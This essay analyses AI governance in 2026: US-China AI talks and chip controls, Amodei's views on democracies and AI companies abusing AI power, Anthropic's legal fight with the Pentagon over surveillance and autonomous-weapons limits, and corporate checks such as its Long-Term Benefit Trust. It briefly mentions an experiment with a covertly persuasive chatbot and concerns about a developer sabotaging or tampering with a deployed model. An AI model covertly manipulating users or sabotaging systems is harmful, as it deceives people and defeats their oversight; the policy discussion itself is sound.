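The lead was also supposed to help democracies negotiate. In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

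The United States published its rule on data centres in the same week as Trump's visit, and the talks went ahead. This gives Amodei some support against the common objection that a country can't restrict China's access to chips while asking for its cooperation.

But there is little sign that the democracies' lead brought about what China offered. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, China accepted no published limit on its developers that inspectors could check. It also turned away most of the H200 chips that Washington was willing to sell, contrary to how Amodei expects a rival that has fallen behind to behave.

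Tegmark's theory of a suicide race fits China's behaviour somewhat better. He expected China to race if the West did, and Beijing's drive to make its own chips is consistent with that. But it is equally consistent with China having always intended to make them, and China was spending heavily on its chip industry long before 2022. Tegmark also hoped that both governments would impose strict safety standards out of fear for their own power. Both now talk about human control, but neither requires developers to prove they can keep control of a model before they build it.

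Ordinary politics explains Washington's record on chip sales better than either man's theory does. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers believe that whoever first builds something like AGI wins, but a government acting on that belief would not have licensed H200s for a quarter of the proceeds. Trump relaxed the controls after a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang, and his administration tightened them as Congress prepared to investigate smuggling. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, shows senators of both parties attacking the sales and Elizabeth Warren asking why the government had let Huang make them.

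The November rule could provide a better test. Data centres that serve large Chinese customers must have licences by mid-February 2027. If Amodei is right about chips, Chinese developers that relied on renting them abroad, as Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly did, should fall further behind over the following year than those that did not. Researchers would need to allow for any H200s that Beijing lets in from Hong Kong.

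How both sides respond to a wider gap would be more informative. If Amodei is right, it should lead American companies to wait longer before using new models and make China readier to accept limits that outsiders can verify. If Tegmark is right, it should lead China to spend more on catching up and developers in both countries to test their models less. American companies might also gain another six months on China and keep the waiting period at 14 days, because they would still be only weeks ahead of one another.

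## Who restrains democratic governments and AI companies?

An AI lead large enough to hold back China would also give democratic governments new power over their own citizens. In 2024 Amodei trusted democracies with military superiority and said very little about how they might abuse it. He addressed the subject in January 2026, in the third section of *The Adolescence of Technology*, which ranks the groups that might use AI to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies.

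### An immune system that can attack the body

Amodei still wants to arm democracies with AI, because he sees no other way to resist autocracies that have it. He compares democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it.

His main worry is the same as with dictatorships, that AI tools leave few people able to refuse orders. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. Many of the soldiers were visibly reluctant to use force, and enough legislators got inside to vote against the decree within hours. The operators of a drone army would not have to face a legislator, and Amodei fears too few "fingers on the button". He adds that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies, which he doesn't name.

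He proposes that democracies use AI for national defence in all ways except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He applies this to four uses of AI:

- **Domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda:** Democracies should never use AI for these.
- **Fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy:** Democracies may need both, but only with extreme care and close oversight, perhaps by the legislature or the courts as well as the executive.

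The rule leaves many cases open. London's police use live facial recognition to compare faces in crowds with a watchlist, and Chinese police do much the same. Whether this makes Britain more like China depends on who is on the list, how long the police keep the images, and whether a court can stop the police. The law has to settle these questions, and Amodei thinks American law is out of date.

### Conversations on a street corner

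Amodei thinks the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, would probably still allow the government to record every conversation people hold in public. Until recently, Americans had privacy in public partly because the government could not have paid enough people to listen to all the recordings. AI could transcribe and compare them and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens.

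Amodei's worry has a good legal basis. In 1967 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public, so a police officer may listen to two people arguing loudly at a bus stop.

But he may underestimate the courts. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's phone location records, although anyone could have watched that person in the street. Baltimore's police photographed the city from aeroplanes for much of each day, and in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against them because officers could use the pictures to reconstruct people's movements. A judge could reason the same way about recorded conversations. Still, the Baltimore judges split eight to seven, and the programme had ended by the time they ruled. Amodei would support new legislation, or even a constitutional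 amendment, so that citizens would not have to wait for a court.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic was already arguing with the Pentagon about two limits of this kind when Amodei published these ideas. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

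These limits differ a little from the ones in Amodei's essay, which completely rules out propaganda but not autonomous weapons. In the negotiations, he objected to autonomous warfare mainly on practical grounds, telling officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for it, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he also argued from principle that AI allows things existing law was not written to address.

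In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its limits and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. The dispute then escalated quickly:

- **9 January 2026:** Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into all its AI contracts.
- **24 February:** Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or else use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without limits.
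- **26 February:** Amodei refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.
- **27 February:** More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred all companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.
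- **4 March:** Emil Michael, the official whose memo justified that decision, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the other that the military couldn't do without it.

In his memo, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this complaint to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had told Palantir, the contractor through which the military used Claude, that it had concerns about Claude's role. Anthropic suggested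 that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection.

The claim that Anthropic could disable Claude did not hold up in the lawsuit, because Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. Nor can it see what the military asks the model. The government then argued that Anthropic might instead tamper with a future version.

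### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | Section 3252 | The 2018 supply chain security law |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a military system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work |
| Where Anthropic sued | The federal district court in Northern California | The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
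| First ruling | Suspended the government's measures in March | Left the exclusion in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, on 27 August | For the government, by two votes to one, on 25 September |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The Pentagon had recorded no concern about Anthropic as a supply chain risk before Hegseth announced his decision, and Michael finished his memo one business day after the announcement.

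In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the broader law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Even without a remote switch, Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the military will need new versions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But that is a reason to be careful with every AI supplier, and in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of this kind.

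Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop deception and sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The judges disagreed mainly about motive. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for what it had said, while Katsas concluded that the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The evidence of punishment is strongest for Trump's order, which led even the agency that regulates housing finance to stop using Claude, though it had no need for autonomous weapons. Keeping Claude out of military systems is much easier to defend.

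On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would rehear the case. He noted that the full court had overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

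For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them, but other agencies may still use it. The Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Yet news outlets reported in the spring that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. Lin saw this as further evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage.

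### Should a contractor have a say?

The government has a serious democratic argument. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, supported the Pentagon in court. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the American people. Voters can replace a president who misuses AI, and Congress can cut off his funding, but neither can remove Amodei from Anthropic.

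A supplier's own judgement can also lead it to fail an ally. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Whether or not he was right, nobody had elected him to make that decision. Michael told the court that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits, which would work badly during a battle.

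The weakness of this argument is that government lawyers usually decide first whether a secret programme is lawful, and voters can't punish abuses they don't know about. For years the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, with the approval of a secret court. The public learned of this in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. Until that ruling, a company that had agreed to "all lawful uses" would have had no contractual reason to object.

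Anthropic's defenders can also point out that refusing to sell something is different from giving orders. Anthropic did not try to stop the Pentagon from buying another company's AI, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The telephone company Qwest set a precedent after the attacks of September 2001 by refusing to give the National Security Agency its customers' call records without a court order, while AT&T cooperated.

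Refusals like these could replace some of the protection that citizens would lose if a government no longer needed thousands of willing soldiers. But one company's refusal does little if a competitor is willing to help. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order.

If every leading company refused, the protection would be real, but a few executives would then have the veto that Hegseth complained about. The problem gets worse if AI becomes the main source of military power, as Amodei expects, because no government could leave its country's defence dependent on one company's consent.

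The two arguments are easier to reconcile while there are several suppliers, because officials can decide what the military does and each company can decide what it will sell. Lin's ruling preserves both freedoms by letting the Pentagon drop Claude but not punish Anthropic for its views. The government and AI companies should not use private contracts to settle how closely the state may watch its citizens, because those limits no longer apply when the state signs with another supplier. Congress can set limits that bind every supplier and agency.

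### Turning the limits into law

In June 2026, in the fourth section of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggested some laws to Congress. Besides the right to AI advice, he made three proposals:

1. Fully autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, should answer to courts, legislation and senior human overseers instead of blindly following orders. A legal panel or the courts could control an off switch, or developers could train the weapons to recognise and obey legitimate authority. Congress could require both.
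2. Nobody should use such weapons inside the United States, and the ban should cover the police. Amodei accepts their use against foreign attackers, such as Russia in Ukraine.
3. The government should no longer be able to buy data that Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk for surveillance or law enforcement.

South Korea's crisis is a useful test of the first proposal. The country's constitution required the president to lift martial law once parliament demanded it. A properly trained drone could perhaps have recognized this and stopped obeying him. Deciding whom to obey would be much harder if two candidates both claimed to have won an election and the courts were divided. With an off switch, the weapon wouldn't have to interpret the constitution, but someone would have to be willing to use the switch against the president, and a foreign enemy might attack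 it.

The second proposal is simpler because it doesn't require anyone to identify the rightful commander in a crisis. But it would still depend on government officials obeying the ban when they most wanted to break it.

The third would close a gap that the Supreme Court left in 2018, when it required a warrant for phone location records. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it bought such data from commercial brokers without a warrant, because it didn't think the ruling applied to data it bought. If the government can buy records of a citizen's movements, purchases and browsing, AI can combine them, without any microphones, into a picture as revealing as Amodei's street recordings.

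Congress came closest to acting on this problem before Amodei wrote about it. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never voted on the bill. Congress does not appear to have enacted any of his three proposals by early December 2026. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a Secretary can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

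In June, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block dangerous models, provided there was protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He had good reason to include this condition, since Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left" company three months earlier, but he didn't explain what the protection would be. If officials could delay one company's model for months while approving a friendlier competitor's, a court victory might come too late to help.

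### Who can overrule Anthropic?

Amodei lists AI companies among the threats, though he finds it "somewhat awkward" to do so. They control large data centres, understand the best models better than anyone else, and may be able to influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. He worries that a company could use its products to brainwash its users, though the eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot suggests this would be hard with current models. In June he cited the British East India Company, which ruled much of India with its own army, as an example of a business that took on the powers of a state.

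Amodei thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough to restrain AI companies, because it is meant to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. He suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware in private, use their products for propaganda, or let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability.

Anthropic's main safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the company's board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees could choose one of five directors at first and three later. With a majority, they could dismiss Amodei, which is more power than outsiders have at most companies.

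But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share filing that the founders can override the Trust if the employees support them, and that they will largely run Anthropic through a special share of their own. He expects the Trust to take charge only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, with no particular focus on AI safety.

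OpenAI's experience suggests that the employees' role matters. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not keep him out. Anthropic's trustees would face a similar problem if they tried to remove a popular founder, and the company's rules give the staff a formal way to support the founder.

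The public has even less power. Citizens do not elect the trustees, who are supposed to act for humanity's benefit. Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, lets only shareholders sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. In a listed company, they generally need shares worth at least $2 million to sue.

Going public has not given ordinary investors much control either. Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered only one of them to the public, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This structure lets the founders put safety ahead of profit even if shareholders object, but it also lets them put other goals ahead of safety.

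Financial pressure doesn't depend on votes. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. It can hardly afford to stop growing. Some of its suppliers are also its investors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Google bought about $10 billion worth of shares in the IPO, and that Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion worth.

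Outside evaluators are a newer check. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Karpf doubts that evaluators will stay independent without a regulator behind them. Evaluators also mainly study the danger from the models themselves. They could help check whether Anthropic keeps the promises Amodei suggests, for instance by looking for unexplained use of computing power by a single executive, but Anthropic would first have to make those promises and let them investigate.

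The best evidence of Anthropic's restraint may be its conduct towards the Pentagon. It told the court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but it still refused to give up the two limits. A company interested only in money would probably have signed. This shows that Amodei was willing to risk billions in revenue for a principle he believed in, but it doesn't protect the public if he or a successor changes his mind.

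### The work with Palantir

In November 2024, a month after Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic began supplying Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, a data-analysis company. Critics thought that supplying these agencies contradicted Anthropic's reputation for caution. Palantir also builds software that helps the US immigration authorities find people to deport. Anthropic warns about mass surveillance, yet its partner is one of the best-known makers of surveillance software, even if Claude plays no part in the deportation work.

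Amodei's belief that democracies need AI for their defence is a good reason to work with the Pentagon, though it doesn't resolve the objection to Palantir. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) found close ties between the military and four AI companies, including Anthropic, in records that The Intercept sued to obtain. Apart from the two limits in dispute, Anthropic had agreed to nearly everything the Pentagon wanted, though the dispute can make it look like an opponent of the military.

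The court case also revealed a more basic problem, which is that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits and no direct view of how the military used Claude. This helped Anthropic in court, since a company that can't reach its model can't sabotage it during a war. But Anthropic also could not have known whether the military was keeping its promises, and might have learned from news reports if Claude had helped compile a list of disloyal Americans.

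The limit on surveillance also protected only Americans. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, which can include the messages of people in allied democracies. Amodei's coalition principles would require members to reject repression at home, but he doesn't say whether they could spy on one another's citizens. If they could, each government might obey a ban on watching its own people and still get information about them from an ally.
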